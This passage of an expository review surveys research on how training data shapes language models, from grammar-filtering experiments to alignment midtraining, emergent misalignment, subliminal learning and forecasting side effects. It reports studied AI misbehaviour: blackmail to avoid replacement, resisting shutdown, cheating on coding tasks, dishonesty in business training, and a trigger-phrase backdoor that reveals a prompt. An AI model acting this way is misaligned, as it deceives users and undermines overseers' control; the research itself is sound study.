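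Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 constructions, in each of the five starting models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to each construction, since removing its own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another construction's evidence.

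The influential sentences often shared part of the target's structure. One test measures whether a model prefers "themselves" or "itself" after a long subject, and one influential sentence for it was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Choosing sentences by shared vocabulary worked less well. Surprisingly, removing 60,000 influential indirect examples did more harm than removing 60,000 direct ones in the five cases with enough direct examples to compare. But Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence, so the comparison does not show that indirect evidence is generally stronger.

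The biggest drops were mostly in constructions the models had barely learned, where a small disturbance can change many answers. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed, and such examples would probably rank as influential.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions could find sentences already known to have taught a model something. They identified these sentences by training one model with them and another without, then checked whether influence functions ranked them among the top ten.

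With the best approximation, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were relevant for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 51% were for two other constructions and 30% for words like "himself". A simple search for matching words got 100% for words like "himself". For facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, the best result was 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still related to the target. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "the boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues found that such sentences can matter, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the method failed.

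Sindlinger and colleagues also found large losses, which are hard to reconcile with the small ones Patil and colleagues had found. They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the earlier studies used. At the two largest sizes, filtering reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of their four constructions. With words like "ever" and "anymore", for example, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%.

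The choice of constructions probably explains much of this. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose ones that seemed to depend on particular examples, and they tried to remove the whole phenomenon. By contrast, Patil and colleagues removed "ever" after "only" but left it in questions and after "not". The larger models had also learned the constructions better in the first place, so their performance could fall further. Facts were the exception. Removing the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy by only three or four points, from about 20%.

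### A model with an elementary school education

These filters removed a construction but left most of the related ones. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) removed almost everything American children learn after about age 11. Li, Zeller and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 88 billion tokens of text suitable for kindergarten to fifth grade, and a control model of the same size on unfiltered text from the same source.

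Having a language model grade every document would have cost about $46 million, so the researchers had one grade a sample and trained cheaper programs to imitate it. They also removed documents with too many words that people learn late, and any with advanced mathematical symbols. The filter was deliberately strict, and on a test set of graded texts it let through none of the advanced ones and only about 35% of the elementary ones. On a second set, it kept 2.5% of 6,000 advanced passages, but the researchers read the ones it kept and judged that only three contained advanced ideas.

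When questioned, the model described gravity as the force that pulls everything down and Schrödinger's cat as a cat with two faces. It did about as well as the control on elementary mathematics and much worse on material taught later. Even with 1,024 attempts at each eighth-grade problem, it solved fewer than half as many as the control.

Li and colleagues then tried three ways of getting past this limit:

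- **A larger model.** Going from 0.6 billion to 5 billion internal numbers helped with elementary problems and somewhat with those for sixth and seventh grade, but hardly at all with eighth grade.
- **Post-training.** They trained the model on worked solutions and then rewarded correct answers. It improved a lot on elementary problems and only a little beyond them, even when the rewarded problems included advanced ones. The control improved much more on the advanced problems.
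- **Examples in the prompt.** Three worked solutions to similar problems gave no gain beyond fifth grade, and neither did written explanations.

So the finding that one model did fairly well without "a beautiful five days" is compatible with the finding that another failed without algebra. The first model's corpus still contained thousands of sentences that treat an amount as one thing. For the second model, the filter had also removed material related to algebra, and performance declined gradually from the grades whose problems still resembled elementary arithmetic.

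The model may have failed on advanced problems partly because it had trouble reading some of the questions, since the filter also removed difficult vocabulary and complicated sentences. Longer post-training might achieve more, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may learn better from examples in a prompt. They also warn against treating the model as a child, because it was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit ones, which children learn first.

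### Ten experiments in one training run

Each condition in these experiments requires training at least one new model, and usually several, to separate the effect of the text from chance. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their results, which took about 5,700 GPU hours even though each model was tiny by current standards. A single training run of Li and colleagues' much larger model took 100 hours on eight processors.

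Redoing only part of the training saves money. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, start from a saved copy of a half-trained model, edit chosen documents in the next stretch of text, and repeat only that stretch. They used this to study how models learn facts, for instance by breaking up documents that mention both Paris and France, and found that the documents they could identify as relevant did not fully explain what the models had learned. Because the model has already read the text that came before that point, this method can show what one stretch of text added but not what would have happened without that kind of text from the start.

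Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, instead put ten experiments into one training run. They trained models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments changed 1.8%. One experiment added facts about invented people and things, another added a trigger phrase that made the model reveal its prompt, and a third added the answers to test questions. Five of the ten repeated earlier studies and got the same general results. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the main model scored 55.2%, against 55.5% for an ordinary model trained on the same text without the experiments.

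The method works only if the experiments do not affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the probability distribution of each one's result stays the same whichever others are present. Testing every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 training runs, so they use a check that takes less compute. They briefly train a saved copy of a partly trained model on text containing a high proportion of one experiment's data (about 1%), then measure the outcomes of all ten. They repeat this for each experiment and for all ten together. If one experiment's data changes another's outcome, the two should not share a training run.

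To show that the check can detect interference, they tried it on sets of test questions they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to an easy set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points. They found no significant effect of any of the ten experiments on another. However, the check was unsuitable for one of the ten, which concerned memorised text. It also relies on short bursts of training to predict the effects of a full run, and it could miss interactions that appear only among particular groups of three or more experiments.

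Bordt and Pawelczyk expect the approach to work best when small changes to the data have large effects on narrow outcomes. Many filtering experiments do not fit that description. Misra and Mahowald removed about 5% of their corpus to balance adjectives and numbers after "a". Dai and colleagues found that related constructions share some of their indirect evidence, so removing it for one would disturb the others. Text chosen to change a model's values may be even less suited to a shared run if it also changes the model's behavior on other subjects.

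## Language models trained on data chosen to shift their values

Removing "a beautiful five days" from a corpus changes how a model handles one rare kind of phrase. Researchers have also chosen training text to change what a model does when it could deceive someone or avoid being switched off. They call a model *aligned* if it acts as its developers intend in such situations, and *misaligned* if it lies, seeks power or otherwise works against them. Some train models on the chosen text from the start, which is much like raising a chick in a chamber. Others fine-tune a finished model, which already has dispositions.

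### Text about good and bad AI

Much of the internet's writing about AI shows it turning against people. A language model that learns from this writing how AI behaves may behave that way itself, an effect some researchers call *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text. This second stage, between pretraining and post-training, is called *midtraining*.

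The researchers trained four models on text that differed in how it portrayed AI. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most documents about AI, along with fiction about menacing machines such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining documents. The other two models learned from ordinary text plus a small share (about 1%) of documents written for the purpose by language models. These were invented news stories, lectures, research papers and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, and the AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

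To score misalignment, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, and the bad one would help an AI achieve almost any goal. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it follow the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The researchers put every question in eight formats, half of them with the answers in reverse order, and counted how often the model picked the bad action.

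The researchers had produced thousands of documents about situations like the one in each of 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| What the model saw about AI | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
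| Ordinary text and added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the more impressive of the two large drops, because the model's training data included no documents about those situations. The model still had plenty of indirect evidence, since the textbook questions cover similar temptations, such as deception and seeking power, and have the same two-option form.

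Random answers would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% are hard to interpret. The model that learned from documents about bad AI did not come to prefer bad actions overall, although it could have had strong preferences on particular questions that averaged out to near 50%. These results are good evidence that text about well-behaved AI can make a model choose well, but weak evidence that text about badly behaved AI makes it choose badly. However, the filtered model's score of 31% suggests that ordinary writing about AI has some harmful effect.

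### What was left after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. They fine-tuned them on 2.15 million example conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and trained them to prefer the better answer in 270,000 pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 after.

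After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so tests run only before post-training would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already learned to represent it.

The researchers also varied when the models saw the documents. In models tested before post-training, half a billion tokens of these documents near the end of training had a larger effect on the models' choices than ten times as many tokens spread throughout training. After post-training, the model that had seen documents about good AI throughout training made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that had seen them only in a short final stage. These models show no sign of an early sensitive period, unlike Hymovitch's rats, which benefited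 much more from early experience than from late experience.

This raises doubts about the proposal in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) that developers should build in values from the first token of training. The paper suggests rewriting the corpus as the experiences of a single narrator, who might say "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" before the novel begins. It reports no experiments, and Tice and colleagues did not test text of this kind, so starting early might still matter for such text.

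Tice and colleagues could not repeat the training to see how much their results varied by chance, because each of their four models took about 20,000 GPU hours. Adding the documents about good AI lowered average scores on ordinary benchmarks by two to four points.

### OpenAI's larger model

Choosing between two printed answers is very different from acting as an agent. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported testing the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy learned from 230,000 documents about good AI, another from the same number about bad AI, and a third from neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not safety training, which could have obscured the documents' effect.

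On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. The copy trained on good AI and the copy trained on bad AI scored about the same on five of seven conversation tests. On the other two, the copy trained on good AI was less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the copy trained on bad AI showed more concern for human well-being. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks on which it could cheat, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

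After training on either set of documents, the model was at least as well aligned in conversation as it was without them. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. If so, counting good and bad examples would be a poor way to predict the documents' effect.

The study shows that an effect measured on tests that resemble the training text can fade in more realistic situations. It does not show that midtraining on documents is useless for agents, because it used only one kind of document and 340 million tokens may have been too few.

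### Teaching a model what its developers intend

Training documents can also describe the values of the model being trained. In 2026, Chloe Li and colleagues proposed *model spec midtraining*, which trains a model on documents about its developers' specification for its behaviour before training it on example conversations. A model that learns from examples alone to decline a request might be following a principle or just avoiding a topic. The earlier documents are meant to make the model more likely to learn the principle.

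Anthropic has used a similar method for its Claude models, whose specification it calls a constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario where the model was about to be shut down. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved admirably, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They report that gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

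The stories helped even though they weren't about blackmail. To explain this, Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude's safety training at the time covered too few situations like this one, since it consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. They think that in a dramatic scenario where the model could act, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

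In the same study, fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of transcripts, so the actions in a dataset are not enough to predict what a model will learn from it.

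In a third set of conversations, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, with no temptations for the assistant itself. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the best transcripts, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of alignment.

Anthropic's results look much better than OpenAI's, but the two companies used different documents, training and tests. Blackmail was the one kind of behaviour both tested, and OpenAI's documents about good AI also reduced it. OpenAI's average over many agent tasks is probably a better guide to how far the effect spreads.

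### Examples that fit two motives

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a small invented world to find out when such documents work. The model acts as a dispatcher that assigns trading crews to voyages. It can either hire the cheapest crew every time or follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews and never mentions price. One copy of the model was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

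Both copies then learned from 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. The examples gave no reason to favour one motive over the other, just as Garimella and colleagues' virtual chicks received the same reward for approaching the object or its background. Baines and colleagues then tested the copies on voyages where the two motives conflicted. With GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, the copy raised on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy raised on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had given each copy an inductive bias that determined which motive it learned from the ambiguous examples.

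Baines and colleagues next replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining. The second copy's preference for the cheapest crew fell to 46%.

The reversal makes some sense because, once 164 examples favour price over the charter, "choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 examples and the charter fits only 98% of them. Fine-tuning would therefore tend to produce the rule about price. The profit-raised copy may have changed less because choosing the cheapest crew is simpler than applying a charter with several clauses. Even so, 164 examples is a remarkably small number compared with the thousands of events contradicting object permanence that the chicks in the unnatural world saw while still searching in the natural place.

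Talking to the first copy would not have revealed the change, because it still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often after the contrary examples as before. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of fixed examples, some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then hired the cheapest crew anyway.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing dispatchers applying them.

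Baines and colleagues agree with Chloe Li and colleagues that such documents can affect how a model generalizes from later examples, but conclude that the effect is fragile. They ran most conditions only once and acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used. Their world is also far simpler than a real assistant's work. But the sensitivity they found is still worrying, because real post-training data probably contains some examples that favour the wrong motive.

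### Conditional pretraining

Another approach is to give a model a separate control during pretraining, so that its developers can set its behaviour later. Castillo, Liu and colleagues explain the reason with a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. To predict the next word, it has to judge from the text so far which source it is reading:

P(next word) = P(next word if Wikipedia) × P(Wikipedia given the text) + P(next word if Reddit) × P(Reddit given the text)

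Suppose a slang word has a 1% chance of coming next on Reddit and no chance on Wikipedia. If the text so far is 10% likely to be from Reddit, the word has a 0.1% chance. If someone adds a few chatty sentences that make Reddit 90% likely, the word's chance rises to 0.9%. Whoever writes the text therefore controls which kind of writer a language model imitates, and can use this to get around the model's safety training.

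In *conditional pretraining*, the model receives a description of the coming text, such as its source, as a separate input. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) described text using 844 features derived from patterns inside another language model. For each segment of the corpus, they told the model that some of these features were present and others absent. The model could use this input to predict the text, but the text could not alter the input.

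The 3-billion-parameter model responded more strongly to control through its separate input than comparable open models did to prompts or direct changes in their internal activity. It also better resisted text designed to override that control. A smaller version beat an ordinary model with the same number of parameters and training recipe, which suggests that the separate input explains the advantage.

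This method does not commit a model to particular values, which Castillo and colleagues present as an advantage. But a forecaster would need to know the model's control settings as well as its training data, because two copies trained on identical data could behave differently if someone had set their controls differently.

### What the starting model leaves behind

If pretraining affects values, two models should differ even after identical post-training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues looked for such differences in polite speech, where people often have to choose between being truthful and being kind. Their method assumes that a speaker chooses words according to a weighted sum:

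value of a remark = a × how informative it is + b × how kind it is + c × how well it presents the speaker's motives

Someone who thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five could say "terrible", which is informative, or "good", which is kind. People who want to be both often say something like "not amazing". The researchers can estimate the weights *a*, *b* and *c* from many such choices.

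Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, trained copies of two models, Qwen and Llama, on two sets of human or AI preferences using two training methods, which gave eight combinations. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. One preference dataset made both models more informative and the other made them kinder, but Qwen generally remained more informative than Llama with either dataset.

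The exception was a measure of the balance between truth and kindness that a speaker wants to convey. One training method brought this balance to about the same value in all four of its combinations, so the starting model's influence does not always last.

Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting differences partly to pretraining data, but they did not vary that data. Qwen and Llama also differ in design, and both had learned to follow instructions before the experiment began. The result is stronger evidence for an effect of the starting model than for an effect of its pretraining text.

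### Insecure code and old bird names

Fine-tuning can change dispositions that seem unrelated to the new data. The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misaligned much more broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

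They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o and a copy fine-tuned on secure code gave almost none.

In another comparison group, the assistant supplied the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. Models trained on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned. The flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which depended on what the conversation implied about why the assistant was writing it.

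In later work, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph when asked about recent inventions. The data was harmless, so side effects are not limited to bad behaviour.

The bird names fit at least two generalizations. The model could have learned only to use old names for birds, or to answer like someone from the period when people used those names. The data did not favour the second, broader generalization, so the model's inductive bias must explain why the model learned it. That bias presumably reflects the model's earlier training data, which included many books by people who lived in the nineteenth century.

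In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find 6,575 datasets that each produced one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. The searches looked for data that read like ordinary post-training material, and machine-learning researchers found the side effects hard to predict.

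### Numbers that carried a liking for owls

A third kind of side effect comes from training data in which a human reader would find no trace of the behaviour. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in 2025. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything except numbers in the required format. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences, it chose the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

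The model that produces the data is the teacher, and the one that learns from it is the student. The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models. If the sequences had contained a hidden code for owls that any capable model could learn, students built from other starting models should have learned it too.

A toy example shows why the starting model matters. Suppose the teacher and student start as copies of a model with only two internal numbers, *x* and *y*. The model's liking for owls depends on *y*, and its answers to number puzzles depend on 3*x* + *y*. Making the teacher love owls raises its *y* by 1, which also raises its puzzle answers by 1. The student is then trained to match those answers. Training increases both its *x* and its *y*, because both contribute to the answers, so its liking for owls grows even though it was trained only on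 puzzles.

Suppose a different model's puzzle answers depend on 3*x* − *y*. Training it to raise its answers by 1 will increase *x* and lower *y*, so it will like owls less.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this. If a student starts with the same parameters as its teacher, and the teacher has changed only slightly, then a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, cannot move the student away from the teacher overall. The proof covers only small steps, so it cannot be used to predict how strongly a particular trait will pass between real models after long training.

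Some side effects don't require a shared starting model. Ye and colleagues developed their datasets on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and many of the datasets also worked on larger models and on models from other families. Methods based on subliminal learning worked better for simple preferences than for more open-ended behaviours. Some dispositions may be easier to pass on than others, as with the monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers.

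### Choosing a character

One explanation for these effects is *persona selection*. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of writers, and so learns how each kind tends to behave. Post-training then makes it answer as one character, the helpful assistant. On this account, insecure code in the fine-tuning data is evidence about which character the model should play. A character who secretly sabotages a user's program would probably give malicious answers to other questions too.

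A hypothetical example shows how little data it might take to shift a model's values. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the speaker is a careful programmer rather than a saboteur, and that a saboteur is ten times as likely to supply code with a hidden flaw. Each flawed program divides the odds by ten. After three, the two characters are equally likely, and after six, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the saboteur. Training may have a similar result, although it does not carry out this calculation.

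Persona selection explains the security class result particularly well. A careful programmer would also write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, so the code no longer distinguishes a careful programmer from a malicious one. Persona selection also explains the result with the bird names, which are typical of a nineteenth-century naturalist. It fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that a model learned more from an assistant that explained its values, because many characters would refuse to do something bad, including one that is only afraid of being caught.

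Tice and colleagues found that their documents about good AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The documents could still have made a good character more likely to begin with, because thousands of examples would easily overcome such a head start. In the example above, making the careful programmer ten times more likely would only mean that it took one more flawed program to reach the same odds.

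The number sequences are a more serious problem. Models from different families were trained on much of the same internet text, so they presumably learned similar characters. If the number sequences were evidence of an owl-loving character, training on them should have affected students from other families too. The toy model better explains why it didn't, because there the effect depends on how a particular model's internal numbers produce its answers.

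Ye and colleagues list this *geometry* of a model's internals as a rival explanation to persona selection. They describe a method based on it, logit-linear selection, that builds a dataset out of ordinary examples. It gives each response a score:

score = log P(response, with an instruction to have the trait) − log P(response, without it)

Suppose telling a model to love owls raises the probability of some answer about cooking from 1% to 1.1%. Nobody reading the answer would think of owls. But training a model on the responses whose probability rises most can strongly shift it towards loving owls, because many small effects in the same direction add up.

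A third proposal is that ordinary learning from data accounts for these effects, without any special mechanism. The explanations may overlap. A character has to exist somewhere in a model's internal numbers, so selecting a character and moving those numbers in a certain direction could be two descriptions of the same change. I think persona selection best explains the effects of data whose meaning a reader could recognise, such as flawed code or old names, and the geometric explanation better explains the effects of data like the number sequences.

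### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Developers have found similar problems in models they released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, had some training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and left it out of Opus 4.8's training.

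The card discusses the change in connection with Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the concerning behaviour it had seen in other recent models. But Opus 4.8 also fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. It finished with $5,787 at one setting and $2,992 at a higher one, compared with $7,971 and $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

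Ye and colleagues count this as a dataset with a surprising side effect, but Anthropic refers only to training, not to a dataset. It also gives no rate of dishonesty and does not explain how it traced the behaviour to this training. Opus 4.8 probably differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways too, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of the business training.

It is also unclear how far the dishonesty spread beyond business. A model that learns to bargain with untrustworthy opponents may learn to bluff, and bluffing in a simulated negotiation is much closer to its training than praising the enslavement of humans is to writing insecure code. If Opus 4.7 was dishonest mainly in deals, its training taught it an unwanted part of the skill. Becoming less honest with users who wanted help with something else would be a true side effect. Anthropic says it is now working on training that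 improves business skills without making the model less ethical.

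## Predicting a behaviour from the data before training

Anthropic discovered the side effects of its business training only after it had trained Opus 4.7. A developer who could predict such effects could change the data before training and avoid creating a misbehaving model. People are bad at predicting these effects just by reading the data. Programs often do better, but how much better depends heavily on the test.

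### Datasets built to look harmless

Ye and colleagues searched for ordinary-looking datasets with side effects that a reader would have no reason to expect. The eight target behaviours ranged from threatening the user to preferring academia. Each dataset had about 150 questions and answers.

One search method imitated evolution. A language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets, and a program generated data from each description, fine-tuned a small model on it and scored the result. The language model then made small changes to the highest-scoring descriptions for the next round. A second method used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite ordinary answers, with a reward based on how far each rewritten answer would push a student model towards the behaviour. Two other methods adapted subliminal learning.

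The searches produced 9,119 candidate datasets. A stronger judge then rechecked the trained models' answers, and 6,575 of the datasets (72%) still raised the target behaviour above its usual rate. One of these consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

Ye and colleagues tested 25 machine-learning researchers on 64 of the datasets. Each researcher read nine datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each one produced. One of the nine was an easy attention check, which four researchers failed. The other 21 made 168 predictions, and 63% of these named a behaviour that the dataset did produce. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86%.

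Most of the datasets produced several behaviours, and Ye and colleagues decided after the study to accept any of them as a correct answer. Under that rule, random guesses would have scored 50%. If only the intended behaviour counts, the researchers got 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% (one in eight) for random guesses.

Much of the model's 86% came from a single answer. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually chose "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets produced. Someone who always gave that answer would have been right slightly more often than the researchers, so knowing which side effects are common can apparently help more than reading the data for a few minutes.

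These figures are weak evidence of how predictable ordinary data is, because the evolutionary search favoured datasets whose effects language models could not guess. The 64 datasets in the study varied in difficulty, but all came from that search. The researchers did 24 points better than chance on datasets that a panel of three language models had all guessed correctly, and 5 points better than chance on those all three had guessed wrong. Effects are probably easier to predict from data that nobody has optimised to hide them.

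In other ways, the test was easier than a developer's task. The researchers knew that every dataset had a side effect, and they had a list of eight to choose from. A developer has no such list, and many datasets may have no side effect that matters. The collection can't show how common side effects are, because the search discarded datasets that had none.

Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that the data is a sensible place to look for signs of a side effect. They trained five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets produced their side effect in all five. Among the datasets that the whole panel got wrong, the figure was 53%. Some datasets did not produce their effect a second time in the model they were designed for, so even a perfect reader of the data could predict only the probability of an effect.

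### Adding the average of the data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict side effects without anyone having to notice them in the text. Their method uses a model's *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes while processing text, as opposed to the permanent ones that training adjusts. They ran the model on each training example before any fine-tuning, recorded its activations at the last token, and took the average:

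average = (activations for example 1 + … + activations for example n) ÷ n

They then asked the same model test questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and added the average while it answered:

new activations = ordinary activations + α × average

The scaling factor α sets how strongly the average affects the model. If the model then outputs "panda" more often, the method predicts that training on the data will increase its preference for pandas. The method uses an average because each example may carry a faint trace of the preference, along with a lot of information about its own subject. Averaging would cancel much of that information and leave the trace.

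Wang, Xu and colleagues tested this on data that people and language models had screened for any sign of the preference. The percentages show how often Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, named each target:

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
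| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were good. The third got the direction right but did not indicate that the model would name Reagan almost every time. The fourth was completely wrong. After training on ordinary data, the model also named New York only 0.8% of the time, so fine-tuning in general seems to have caused the fall. The averaged activations did not show this effect.

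None of these was a blind forecast. The right scaling factor differs between models and tasks, so Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In a related test of unsafe answers, they list the results for each factor. They reported the factor that gave the highest rate, even though a lower factor would have been closer to the actual rate. A factor of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so the highest rate in the range can't be lower than the starting rate. If they chose the factor for New York in the same way, the method could not have predicted a fall.

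A real forecaster would have to choose the factor in advance, and the choice greatly affects the prediction. With an average taken from 32 examples, the predicted rate for Reagan was 18.8% at a factor of 1, 21.4% at 2 and 3.2% at 3, where the model began to produce repetitive nonsense.

The method's main advantage is speed. For pandas, it took 449 seconds on one processor, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. It also needs little data, since an average of four examples was enough to show that the liking for Reagan would rise. But every example in that dataset came from a source chosen to carry the preference. In a real dataset, a few such examples might be mixed with thousands of others, which would dilute their effect on the average.

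### Which questions will bring out the misbehaviour

Averaged activations can also help to predict where a side effect will appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took models that would later become broadly misaligned and measured, before the training, how far each of 822 test questions was from the average of the training questions:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sets of activations

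Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After training, the questions closest to the data drew the most malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer questions always drew more malicious answers. Before training, the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby questions were not already drawing notably more malicious answers.

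The correlation for single questions is probably weaker, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time. They also reported the result from each model's best layer, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The method assumes that the forecaster already knows the data is harmful, so it predicts which questions are most at risk but not whether there is a risk.

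Their other experiments show how much the form of the data matters. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Both changes reduced the misalignment the data produced, by about half on average. A forecast based only on the data's content would have missed this reduction.

### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors. For malice, they took the difference between a model's activations under instructions to be evil and its activations under instructions to be kind.

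Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for scoring a training example with such a vector:

score = persona vector · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the vector is (1, 0), the training answer gives activations of (5, 2), and the model's own answer to the same question gives (2, 6). The difference is (3, −4), so the score is 1 × 3 + 0 × (−4) = 3. The −4 doesn't count because it lies in a direction unrelated to the trait. Subtracting the model's own answer makes sense because a model learns little from an answer it would have given anyway.

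*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that the original study found a strong correlation between how far training moved a model along the vector for a trait and how strongly the model then showed that trait. The study proposed scoring datasets before training and flagging suspicious ones. It also found that training on mathematics with invalid solutions made models more malicious.

To test persona vectors, Kowal and colleagues made four datasets, each with half harmless and half bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice or arithmetic mistakes. They ranked the examples by score, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. Persona vectors worked well for medical advice and offensive opinions, which resemble the malicious answers the vectors were meant to detect, but were much less reliable for arithmetic. A version that uses less compute by skipping the model's own answers sometimes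 failed to find the harmful examples at all.

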